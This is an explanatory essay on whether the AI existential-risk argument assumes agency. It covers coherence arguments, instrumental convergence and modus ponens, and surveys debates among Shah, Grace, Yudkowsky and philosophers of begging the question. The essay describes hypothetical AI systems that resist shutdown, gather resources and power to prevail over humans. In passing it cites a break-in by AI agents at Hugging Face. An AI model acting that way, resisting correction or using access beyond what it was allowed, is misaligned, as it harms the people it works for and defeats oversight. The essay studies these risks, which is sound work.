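# Splitting the AI risk argument into a conditional and a separate case for agency

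## The argument for AI risk and the charge that it is circular

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the scenarios into two groups. The first covers accidents and misuse, such as using an AI system to create a lethal pathogen, and the second covers systems that adopt goals against human interests. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments, report that a small group expects extinction by default, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and others doubt that it is worth taking seriously.

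The best-known argument for worrying about AI is that once very capable AI arrives, it will pursue its own goals at our expense. Some critics object that people who make this argument assume that advanced AI will have goals, which is the point most in need of proof.

### The argument in outline

The classic argument has four steps:

1. People build AI systems at least as capable as any human at nearly every task, and more capable at some.
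2. At least some of these systems pursue goals. (Agency enters here.)
3. Their goals differ from human goals, badly enough that achieving them would be a disaster for us.
4. The systems gain enough power to prevail.

If all four hold, people lose control of the future and perhaps die. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, follows much the same order and calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight".

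Step 2 introduces agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, and steps 3 and 4 depend on it. Without goals, a system can't have goals that differ from ours, and the usual reason to expect a system to gather power is that power would help it reach a goal. Step 3 draws on the orthogonality thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately aims at, so a highly capable system need not have good aims. Step 4 draws on instrumental convergence, a thesis about the means of achieving goals. Both theses assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind, an assumption that Bales and colleagues say "may deserve further scrutiny".

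Bales and colleagues explain that it is enough for the argument if AI systems are very good at things that bring power, such as spreading misinformation, developing weapons or making money on the stock market. The argument does not require the systems to be conscious or have humanlike desires.

### Goals, means and rankings

A system is goal-directed when the outcomes it steers towards are the best guide to what it will do. Systems can be more or less goal-directed, and a thermostat barely is. The rule that its switch closes when the sensor gets cold is simpler than saying that it aims at 20 degrees, and predicts its behaviour at least as well. The rule also correctly predicts that a lamp beside the sensor will keep the heating off while the room freezes.

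The destination and the traffic predict a route planner's answer better than the details of its code do, so the outcome has some predictive value here. But the program only produces a route. If the driver gives up and goes home, it does nothing to get the car to its destination.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency by observable behaviour, using the example of a chess program. A weaker player cannot predict the program's next move but can predict that it will win. The program counts as an agent because it reliably moves towards checkmate whatever the opponent tries, without any assumption that it "wants" to win. However, it pursues this goal only within the game and does not resist being closed. A person who has decided to become a doctor pursues that goal for ten years, through exams, money trouble and moves between cities, and finds ways around people who stand in the way. The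 argument for catastrophe concerns AI systems somewhere towards the person's end of this range, though how far along they must be is disputed.

Some definitions are much less demanding. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a classifier that only learns to fit its data has no such preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. A language model that has only learned to model human text also lacks goals, though it typically acquires some when developers train it further to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. Few people would worry about a classifier that favors one class, so step 2 can be a very modest claim or a very bold one, depending on the definition used.

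Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as resources and staying in operation, serve almost any final goal, so systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same means. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Staying in operation would also be useful, because the system cannot prove theorems once it has been shut down. There are exceptions (a system with the goal of doing nothing has little use for money), and philosophers dispute some of the proposed means. Salib, for example, doubts that AI systems would seek to improve themselves, because a system might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. The thesis concerns what a system would do if it had a goal, and gives no reason to think that the system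 has one.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so as to represent how an agent ranks them. Under uncertainty, the agent weights each number by the probability of the outcome and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility of an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

A utility maximizer is a system that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* treats this as one well-defined version of the otherwise vague idea of goal-directedness. Suppose a delivery robot's utility function gives 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that gets lost. A shortcut that gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.7, and otherwise loses it, has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A slow road on which the parcel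 is always late has an expected utility of 4, so the robot takes the shortcut. If a lost parcel counts as −20, the shortcut's expected utility is only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and the robot takes the slow road. The utility function may be only an observer's description of the robot's choices, so it need not exist inside the machine.

### The circularity charge

An argument is circular, roughly, when accepting its premises already requires accepting its conclusion. For the AI risk argument, the charge of circularity concerns the words "intelligent" and "advanced". The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still places their definition among the closest to a consensus in the field.

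Under that definition, step 1 of the classic argument becomes the claim that people will build systems that are extremely good at achieving goals. Anything good at achieving goals presumably pursues them, so step 2, that AI systems will pursue goals, follows without any facts about computers. A reader who doubted step 2 has gained no reason to accept it, and should now doubt step 1, which contains the claim she was unsure of. The usual evidence for step 1 doesn't help her. Machines pass exams, write software and prove theorems, which shows ability at tasks, but only the definition connects that ability to the pursuit of goals. In its strongest form, the circularity charge is that the writer assumes agency in step 1 by using a seemingly neutral word, then presents it as a discovery in step 2.

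Legg and Hutter's own commentary lends the charge some support. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they remark that without any objective an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences, and that intelligence comes into effect when there is an objective to apply it to. Their mathematics, set out in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), supports it less well. The measure of a system π is

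Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in a set E.

Here V(π, μ) is the reward the system can expect to collect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, so simpler environments count for more. The goal is part of the environment, in the form of the reward. As Legg and Hutter note, the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". A system could therefore score very well by doing each task it meets and then stopping, without carrying any aim from one task to the next.

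Someone who makes the classic argument therefore has to choose what "intelligent" means. If it includes having aims of one's own, step 2 is true by definition and all the doubt is about step 1. If it means only success at tasks, step 1 is less doubtful, but step 2 needs separate support.

Some published versions of the argument are more open to the charge of circularity than others. Bostrom defines a superintelligence by its cognitive performance, which exceeds that of people in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*), and the definition doesn't mention goals. However, his case for the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, which is closer to Legg and Hutter's definition. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) states the basic worry as a claim about "advanced artificial agents", which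 builds in agency, but he also argues separately that goals make systems more useful. AI Impacts defines superhuman AI by its capability at tasks and then lists reasons to expect goal-directedness, so it avoids the crude form of the charge. A subtler form may remain, because "approximately all tasks" could include running a company for a year, and anyone who grants that a machine will do that may already have granted a fair amount of goal-directedness.

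A definition can also supply part of an argument without making it circular. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) examine a shorter argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" here means having the kind of capabilities required to threaten human survival, so the first premise already implies considerable danger. But a system may be able to destroy humanity and never do so. *AI Survival Stories* treats this as one of the ways humanity might survive.

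A looser version of the complaint is about vocabulary in general. In his 2024 essay *Dreams of AI alignment*, the AI researcher Alex Turner quotes an old memo on programmers who name the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. According to the memo, such a programmer is "begging the question" until proven innocent, and would do better to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something. Turner lists "agent", "reward" and "power-seeking" among the terms that mislead in the same way, and thinks that much of the case for AI accidents rests on word games. One commenter tried the substitution on a well-known risk argument and replied that the argument would still hold if "reward" was replaced with a neutral description of whatever training had reinforced. Turner disagreed, though he also said that he had not written the essay to support the claim about word games.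 The substitution is still a fair test. Anyone can replace "superintelligent" with a list of tasks and see whether step 2 still looks obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, similarly propose replacing the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence with capability and power.

### False premises and missing evidence

Critics often mix the charge of circularity with two other complaints that need different answers. One is that step 2 is false. *Godseed* (2014) lists "AI must be an agent" among the tacit assumptions of writers on AI risk and calls it "quite untrue", citing its author's own work on a passive program that would have all the intelligence of an agent. Calling the assumption tacit comes close to the circularity charge, but calling it untrue is a claim about machines, which a working program of that kind would support. Persuasion's *The Misguided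 Panic About Superintelligence* likewise disputes that AI systems will "grow their own goals" independently of human direction.

The other complaint is that nobody has given enough evidence for step 2, whether or not it is true. Experiments and records of how AI systems behave can answer this complaint, but not necessarily the charge of circularity, which is about what a particular argument relies on for support. Someone who believes a witness because the witness claims to be honest has reasoned in a circle, even if the witness is honest. To avoid circularity, a defender of the AI argument has to give a reason for step 2 that a doubter could accept before accepting step 2.

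### A review of 81 papers

In academic work, the complaint can be that the argument lacks support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for the background assumptions in writing on existential risk from AI, partly because the subject had begun to influence policy. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly publications, for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 contributions, removed 45 duplicates and checked the abstracts of the remaining 188. They then assessed 110 closely and dropped 29 of those as unsuitable. At least two of the three authors read each of the final 81 papers, using a common coding sheet. They asked how the papers define AI and connect it to existential risk, how they handle time and probability, and which material and social conditions they discuss.

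They found that a "considerable proportion" of the papers describe uncontrollable AI in terms of consciousness, sentience, autonomy or similar states. Authors "tend to postulate these circumstances simply as a given" instead of showing that AI can attain such states. In one paper, for example, AI develops motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, data and politics on which AI development depends. They describe AI as a stand-alone "autonomous" agent whose abilities keep growing.

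These findings bear on step 2 less directly than they seem to. The classic argument does not depend on consciousness, which is distinct from goal-directedness. Bareis and colleagues mainly use "autonomous agent" to mean a technology that seems to develop by itself, apart from society, rather than a system that steers towards outcomes. They also report their main findings in words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion", so a reader cannot tell how many of the 81 papers assume goals without argument. Their search left out the books and blogs in which much of the debate has taken place. The review does document a habit among some academic authors of asserting, without argument, that machines will have motives or minds. Bareis and colleagues are criticising an unsupported assumption, and they do not claim that the argument is circular.

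Defenders of the argument often reply by splitting it into two premises. The first is a conditional premise that if advanced AI systems are goal-directed, catastrophe is likely. The second is an agency premise that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed. Defenders argue for the agency premise separately, on grounds that are meant not to depend on the definition of intelligence. These grounds are economic demand for goal-directed systems, the way developers train them, and what competence at difficult tasks requires.

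## How the argument was split into a conditional and a claim about agency

The split grew out of a dispute over whether mathematics alone could establish step 2 of the classic argument, that advanced AI systems pursue goals. Some writers on AI risk seemed to have a way to do this. They reasoned that a very capable system would avoid choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and that a system which always avoids such choices acts as if it were maximizing a utility function. If this reasoning works, we can tell whether AI systems will have goals without studying markets or training methods.

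### The coherence argument

Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple. She pays a cent to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. She now has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and after a thousand such rounds she will have lost 30 dollars.

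No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would need u(apple) > u(banana) > u(cherry) > u(apple), and no number is greater than itself. A trader who ranks the three fruits from best to worst is safe from this scheme, because she soon holds her favourite and refuses to pay for anything else.

Coherence arguments generalize from such cases. The best-known result behind them is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of A, a 20% chance of B and a 30% chance of C. The theorem has four axioms:

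- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in circles.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Defenders of the axioms add that an agent that violates them will, in some situation, make a series of choices sure to leave it worse off, as the fruit trader does.

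The theorem can be read as a result about short descriptions. A full list of someone's choices between pairs of 100 outcomes has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes contains the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, yet 100 numbers are enough to determine the choice between any two of them. The theorem doesn't restrict what the numbers are, so more money need not get a higher number than less, nor staying in operation a higher number than shutting down.

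In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah described how people apply coherence arguments to AI. On this argument, if humans could see that a system much smarter than they are was losing out through inconsistent choices, the system could see it too. It would presumably remove the inconsistency, unless the loss was too small to be worth the trouble. The system would therefore look to us like an expected utility maximizer, which many people consider dangerous. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes the resulting view as one on which advanced AI will tend towards "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

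### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah accepts that a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximizer. His objection is that everything else does too.

He starts from a system's policy, the rule that fixes what it does in every situation. Let h be a history, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and let a be an action. For any policy at all, define

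U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy scores 1 at every step. Over ten steps it scores 10, while a system that departs from the policy even once scores 9 or less, so the policy maximizes U. The same construction works for every policy, so learning that a system maximizes some utility function does not rule out any behaviour.

The construction needs a small fix when runs can differ in length. Suppose a robot's policy lets its battery run flat after step 3, for a total score of 3. A second robot plugs itself in at step 2, loses a point there, and then follows the policy for another hundred steps. It scores far higher, so the original policy no longer maximizes U. In a comment under the post, someone who had used the same construction in an earlier paper suggested scoring every step after the first departure from the policy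 as 0. The second robot then scores 1, and the original policy maximizes U again. The problem does not arise under Shah's assumption that runs go on forever.

Even the fruit trader is a perfect maximizer. Her U gives 1 to swapping an apple for a cherry, 1 to swapping the cherry for a banana, and so on round the circle. The cents she loses do not matter, since U does not depend on money. People do sometimes care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself, so this is less of a cheat than it looks. Suppose someone pays 50 dollars to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to reach Berkeley and another 50 to get back to San Francisco. Her preferences are circular if she cares only about which city she is in, but if she enjoys round trips, the money bought something she wanted.

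How much the axioms rule out therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the axioms rule out no observable behavior. They are more restrictive if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but preferences over snapshots can't express some sensible aims. For example, a writer might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. A snapshot taken in the final year would not establish whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers could be lost or forged. The theorem also gives no reason to think that an AI system will have preferences over snapshots, so that assumption needs separate support.

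AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* condenses the reply into three steps: coherence arguments exclude no behaviour, so behaviour without goals is consistent with them, and therefore they do not imply goal-directed behaviour.

On this diagnosis, the original argument is flawed because "utility maximizer" can mean two things. It can mean a system whose behaviour fits some function like U, which is trivially true of every system, or one that steers the world towards particular outcomes, which is true of only some. The mathematics shows that systems are utility maximizers in the first sense, but the fear of catastrophe depends on their being utility maximizers in the second.

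Shah later offered a quick check on how much the theorem could contribute. A good argument for AI risk should also work in a world without chance, where an AI system predicts everything perfectly. In that world the axioms about lotteries don't apply to anything, and the only remaining requirement is that the system's preferences are not circular. It would be very odd if anyone could derive human extinction from that requirement alone.

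### A robot that twitches at random

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. The simplest way to build one is to connect a random number generator to its motors. Suppose the generator makes the robot twitch left, right, right and left. A function that gives 1 to each of those movements at the step when it occurs, and 0 to everything else, gives this robot a score of 4. A robot that twitched left at the second step would have scored 3. If the robot breaks down at the fifth step, the function gives 1 to breaking down at that step.

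Nobody could have used the function to predict the robot's behavior, because an observer has to see what the robot does at the sixth step before writing down the function's value for that step. One reader called such constructions the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The robot is not goal-directed, because no outcome helps to predict what it will do next.

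The robot also has no use for money, allies or a spare battery. A robot that tries to twitch as much as possible would have a use for all three, and a reason to stop people from switching it off. The two might be hard to tell apart when nothing is interfering with them. Instrumental convergence applies to the second robot because it is trying to twitch, but gives no reason to worry about the first, which twitches without trying to.

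Shah makes a similar point about the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories of the world and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the error leads to nothing worse than a sore toe. The warning is more plausible when the error concerns some broad aim, such as what makes a human life go well, which means it is a warning about goals.

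One objection is that a twitching robot is not intelligent, whereas the argument concerns superintelligence. Shah replies that the robot could contain a model of the world good enough to work out how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, with no connection between the model and the motors. A reader who still would not call this machine intelligent is counting the pursuit of goals as part of intelligence, which is the step at issue in the circularity charge. Stephen Omohundro takes this step openly in *The Basic AI Drives*, an early source for instrumental convergence, where he explains that by calling a system an artificial intelligence "we mean that it has goals which it tries to accomplish". His conclusions about self-protection and resources follow from the assumption that AI systems have goals, so they cannot also support it.

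The better objection is that nobody would build such a thing. Shah agrees, and points out that this is a claim about what people would build.

### Inferring goals from intelligence, or from what people build

Shah distinguishes two arguments that AI systems will be goal-directed. One is that goal-directedness follows from intelligence alone, and the other is that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems. He argues only against the first in his post.

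That inference has to hold for every possible intelligent system, so a single counterexample defeats it, even a useless one. A claim about what people will build is much harder to refute this way because it covers only the systems that companies and laboratories will actually make. A superintelligent robot that twitches is not a counterexample to it, since no company wants to build one. But such a claim needs evidence. In his next post, Shah considers several possible sources, chiefly the economic value of goal-directed systems and the aims of reinforcement learning, and concludes that there are good reasons to expect people to build goal-directed systems by default.

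What people can do about the danger also depends on which argument is right. If intelligence alone were enough to produce goals, the only way to avoid goal-directed AI would be to avoid intelligent AI. But if AI systems have goals because of how developers choose to build them, developers can choose differently. Researchers could look for designs that are nearly as useful without being goal-directed, and others could try to persuade developers to use them.

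Knowing more about how a system works can restore part of the inference. If a system explicitly represents a utility function and maximizes it, Shah would expect goal-directed behaviour most of the time. An explicit function has to be fairly simple, and he thinks simple functions are particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. By contrast, the function he constructed for the twitching robot is just a complete record of the robot's behaviour.

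*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to the post, tries to repair the link between coherence and goals. It grants that the argument is "technically sound", but distinguishes a utility function that merely fits a system's behaviour from one that is a useful model of the system. If thinking of a system as a maximizer helps an observer predict it, the system will seem goal-directed. This way of thinking helps a lot with a chess program but is useless for the twitching robot.

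This is a sensible account of goal-directedness, though Shah had considered a similar one in an earlier post and argued against it. Even on this account, goal-directedness does not follow from intelligence. Someone would still have to show that a simple utility function will usefully predict what advanced AI systems do, and the theorem does not show this.

### Whether anyone made the argument

Some readers thought that Shah had refuted an argument nobody held. His post links to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity. One critical reviewer agrees that theorems of this kind do not imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubts that Yudkowsky thought they did. The reviewer interprets coherence arguments as being about agents that we already take to have goals. On this reading, a goal-directed agent must be an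 expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it.

There is some evidence that Yudkowsky relied on more than a theorem. He claimed that "sufficiently optimised" agents appear coherent, which concerns an agent's history as well as its intelligence. He also put a 75% probability on any agent powerful enough to matter for human survival having come under strong, general optimization pressure, which suggests he didn't think he had proved it.

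Shah answered that it hardly mattered what the original authors had intended, because readers of the well-known talks and essays came away believing that the theorems show AI systems will be goal-directed. He said he would have found a correction extremely useful himself a couple of years earlier. He did not think the arguments for AI risk were wrong, only that they rested on "intuitions and not provable theorems".

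The objection may well be right about Yudkowsky, but it doesn't undermine Shah's conclusion. If coherence arguments describe agents that already have goals, they cannot be the reason to think that AI systems will have goals. A defender needs other support for step 2 whether they accept the reviewer's reading or Shah's.

Another commenter tried to make the argument substantive again by changing what counts as an outcome. The process that produces an agent, such as evolution or engineering, tends to correct behaviour that is clearly a loss by that process's standards. We can therefore treat histories of the world as the same outcome if no such process would distinguish between them. No engineer cares whether a robot twitches left-right-right or right-left-left, so both histories count as one outcome, and no utility function over these outcomes can single out the movements the robot happened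 to make. Calling a system a utility maximizer now means something, but the added meaning comes from facts about evolution and engineers, not from the axioms.

### The exchange of 2026

Yudkowsky responded in a 2026 comment under the post. He wrote that it "seems to completely miss how the actual argument works", and returned to the example of apples, bananas and cherries. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward. If developers use it to train an AI system in an environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will get worse grades, so training will weed them out. Natural selection did the same to animals, which is why in daily life they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

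An objector could always imagine a system with an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades. Yudkowsky answered that reinforcement learning in almost any environment would "crush out" such a preference, along with a preference for histories spent running in circles and wasting energy. As an example from practice, he mentioned the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

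Another commenter replied that the argument needs two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the arguer has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to the agent, then a highly competent agent will show the frightening behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.

The second part cannot support the argument alone, because it is easy to think of desires that would lead to nothing frightening however competently an agent satisfied them. The commenter's example was a desire to reject all planning and take random actions from moment to moment. An agent could satisfy that desire extremely well without ever acquiring resources.

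The commenter readily accepted training as the missing reason. Developers already reward models for results, and the commenter called the argument from this practice "totally valid", but complained that Yudkowsky's earlier writings had tended to take the first part for granted. The commenter also strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but insisted that this is not a theorem, and that the difference between a strong expectation and a theorem matters to anyone trying to make AI safe.

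Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "coherence arguments". Another participant argued that the term had always covered a wide class of considerations, including the pressure that training exerts, and that critics kept narrowing it to make it easier to attack. The commenter who had asked for two parts preferred to separate two claims. The first is a prediction that AI developers will keep training systems on long tasks and rewarding them for results. The second is that systems which are very effective at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximizers. The commenter thought only the second claim should be called a coherence argument.

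The commenter illustrated the difference with a pretend stock market in a high-school class. None of the pupils cares about finishing with a lot of fake money. They want the ticker to show 69 or 666 and will trade at absurd prices to get it there, which creates easy profits that nobody takes. One reply was that these pupils would soon run out of money and traders with coherent strategies would then dominate the market. That is a fair description if at least some traders want the money, but in this class nobody does. The dispute is over whether AI systems will resemble those traders or the pupils.

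Yudkowsky's comment is a good defence of the claim that AI systems will be goal-directed, but it uses the kind of argument Shah had said was still open. It relies on how developers train their systems, so a change in their methods could make it false. It also leaves much unsettled, including what a system would pursue once its task is over. A system that wastes time going in circles will do badly on the task developers are grading, but the grade gives no direct information about what the system would pursue afterwards. Grace had already suggested in 2021 that the debate should be about pressures and probabilities rather than strict logical implication.

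### The form of the split argument

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) contains one of the clearest versions of the split. Before raising her objections, she lays out the case she is going to criticize in three parts:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
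3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace lists separate reasons for each part. For goal-directedness, she gives the economic value of goal-directed behaviour, the possibility that training produces goals even when nobody intends it, and coherence arguments. She uses coherence arguments only to suggest that a system which is already somewhat goal-directed may become more so over time. Previously, they were also needed to explain why a system with no goals would develop them.

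Her outline has the agency premise in part 1. Parts 2 and 3 together make up the conditional premise, with bad goals as the link between having goals at all and ruining the future. Let G stand for "advanced AI systems will be goal-directed" and D for "catastrophe is likely". Leaving aside the assumption that people will build superhuman systems at all, the argument then has this form:

- G.
- If G, then D.
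- So D.

Logicians call this form modus ponens, and it is valid whatever sentences replace the letters. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the two premises. Critics understood the coherence argument as an attempt to derive G from the word "advanced" alone. The split version states G as a separate premise, so a sceptic can ask what evidence supports it.

A sceptic who rejects G can reject the argument, but has not shown that AI is safe, because "if G, then D" and "not G" do not settle whether D is true. An AI system with no goals could still help someone make a lethal pathogen.

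The argument is also valid only if G means the same thing in both premises. Suppose the evidence for G is that companies want software that can finish a day's work without supervision, but the conditional is plausible only for systems that pursue their aims for decades and resist correction. Then G stands for two different claims, and D does not follow.

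## What conditional form can and cannot do about circularity

A valid argument can be useless to anyone who doubts its conclusion. The nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately gave what became the textbook example, an argument that unlimited freedom of speech must always benefit the state because it serves the interests of the community that everyone should be perfectly free to express their opinions. The premise and the conclusion are the same claim in different words, which makes the argument valid but gives someone who doubts the conclusion no new reason to believe it.

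Philosophers call circularity in an argument begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* classes it as an epistemic fault rather than a logical one, because the problem is with our reasons for believing the premises, not with whether the conclusion follows from them. The split version of the AI argument infers D (catastrophe is likely) from G (advanced AI systems will be goal-directed) and "if G then D". It could therefore be valid and still beg the question.

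### Why valid arguments are not all circular

These two premises together contain D, but that is no objection, since the premises of every valid argument contain its conclusion in this sense. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, considers a definition on which an argument is circular if its premises could not be true unless its conclusion were true. He rejects it because it would make all valid arguments circular. One of his examples of a respectable argument is this: if Jane left early, the keys are under the mat; they are not under the mat; so Jane did not leave early. Someone might know the first premise because Jane promised to leave the keys there, and the second from lifting the mat. That person learns something new about Jane by putting the two together.

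A stricter definition counts an argument as circular only if the conclusion is one of the premises. This definition misses too many circular arguments. Someone who argues "P, therefore P" could switch to "P or Q; P or not-Q; therefore P". Neither premise is P, but if her only reason for accepting them is that she believes P, the argument gives her no new reason to believe it.

Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, distinguishes two kinds of circularity. In equivalency circularity, a premise and the conclusion are the same claim, as in Whately's example. In dependency circularity, a premise differs from the conclusion but relies on it for support. For example, Smith applies to a bank for credit, and when the manager asks for a reference, Smith says a friend will vouch for him. The manager asks how he can know that the friend is trustworthy, and Smith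 assures him that she is. The manager can rely on this assurance only if he already trusts Smith, but whether to trust Smith is what he was trying to decide.

If the manager also knew the friend from years of doing business with her, the reference would be good despite the loop. Walton mentions a similar dispute about geologists, who date fossils by the layers of rock around them and date the layers by their fossils. Some people have defended this reasoning as circular but not vicious. Lower layers are usually older whatever fossils they contain, so the reasoning has some support from outside the circle.

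### Where the accounts differ

In *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (2009), Ritola compares an objective account with a subjective one. On the objective account, developed by John Biro, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first being justified in believing the conclusion. On the subjective account, whether an argument begs the question depends on how the person arguing came to hold her beliefs. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defends a version of this account in *Begging the question* (1999). On his version, as Ritola summarizes it, an argument begs the question if someone's belief in a premise depends on her belief in the conclusion, or on her reason for believing the conclusion.

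Suppose two people argue that Jones is a bachelor because he is a man who has never married. The first found his marital status in municipal registers. The second decided from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and then forgot where that belief came from. Only the second begs the question on the subjective account, but neither does on the objective account, because it is possible to find out whether a man has married without first deciding that he is a bachelor.

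Frank Jackson considered circularity from the listener's side in *Petitio and the Purpose of Arguing* (1984), and again in his book *Conditionals* (1987). Davies explains in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects* (2008) that Jackson thinks people who argue to convince implicitly offer evidence for their premises, which listeners can rely on. On this view, an argument begs the question if anyone sane who doubted its conclusion would have background beliefs that make this evidence worthless.

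Beebee (2000), in *Transfer of Warrant, Begging the Question and Semantic Externalism*, replaces "anyone sane" with a particular audience. Her example is an argument from a newspaper's report that the Crows, an Australian football team, won the Grand Final to the conclusion that they did. A fan who doubts the conclusion because she thinks another team is much better can accept the newspaper as evidence. Someone who doubts that the external world exists can't, because she also doubts that there are newspapers. The argument begs the question against the sceptic but not against the fan. Sgaravatti also makes circularity relative, but to the evidence a person has.

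For the AI risk argument, Jackson's and Beebee's accounts are more useful than Sinnott-Armstrong's. Suppose two writers publish the same case for G, word for word. One was convinced as a teenager that AI would destroy the world, and came to believe that AI systems would have goals because the catastrophe seemed to require it. The other reached G by studying what companies buy. On Sinnott-Armstrong's account, only the first writer begs the question. But how the writers came to believe G matters little to a reader deciding whether to worry. She needs to know whether the published reasons are reasons for her to believe it. Beebee's account also explains how one article can beg the question against some critics and not others.

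### Supposing G and asserting it

We usually establish a claim such as "if G then D" by conditional proof. We suppose G, reason from it to D, and drop the supposition. A traveller might suppose that the last train has gone, work out that a taxi home would cost 60 dollars, and conclude that if the train has gone, she needs 60 dollars. She hasn't assumed that the train has gone, and may even be sure that it hasn't.

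In the same way, a writer who supposes G and works out the consequences does not beg the question about G. A critic who is certain that AI systems will never have goals can agree with every step. However, the conditional form removes only the assumption that G is true. The traveller's conclusion still depends on what taxis charge, and the case for "if G then D" usually depends on claims about how powerful AI systems will be and how far their goals will differ from ours.

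Conditional proof also cannot establish D. To conclude that she needs 60 dollars, the traveller has to find out that the train has gone. Logicians call this step detachment. For AI, it means asserting G and giving reasons for it. Someone who argues only for the conditional but announces D in a book title still has to argue for G. Walton (1991) analyses begging the question as a tactic for evading a legitimate burden of proof.

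Logically, the split adds little. "G, and if G then D" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "G and D", because once G is true, the conditional holds only if D is true as well. Yet "G and D, therefore D" would convince nobody. Davies reports Jackson's explanation of the difference, which is that a speaker who chooses the premises "P" and "if P then Q" implies that the case for the conditional is separate from the case for P, so that the two cases "do not stand or fall together". A speaker who has no separate case is guilty of what Jackson calls "misleading advertising". By this standard, defenders who split the AI argument commit themselves to producing two separate cases, and the value of the split depends on how good those cases are.

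### Two ways the circle can return

One way is through the definition of G. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the argument that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, since wrongness is part of what the word means, so people who think capital punishment is justified will not agree to call it murder. Someone who calls it murder without arguing for the label has assumed the answer to the disputed question.

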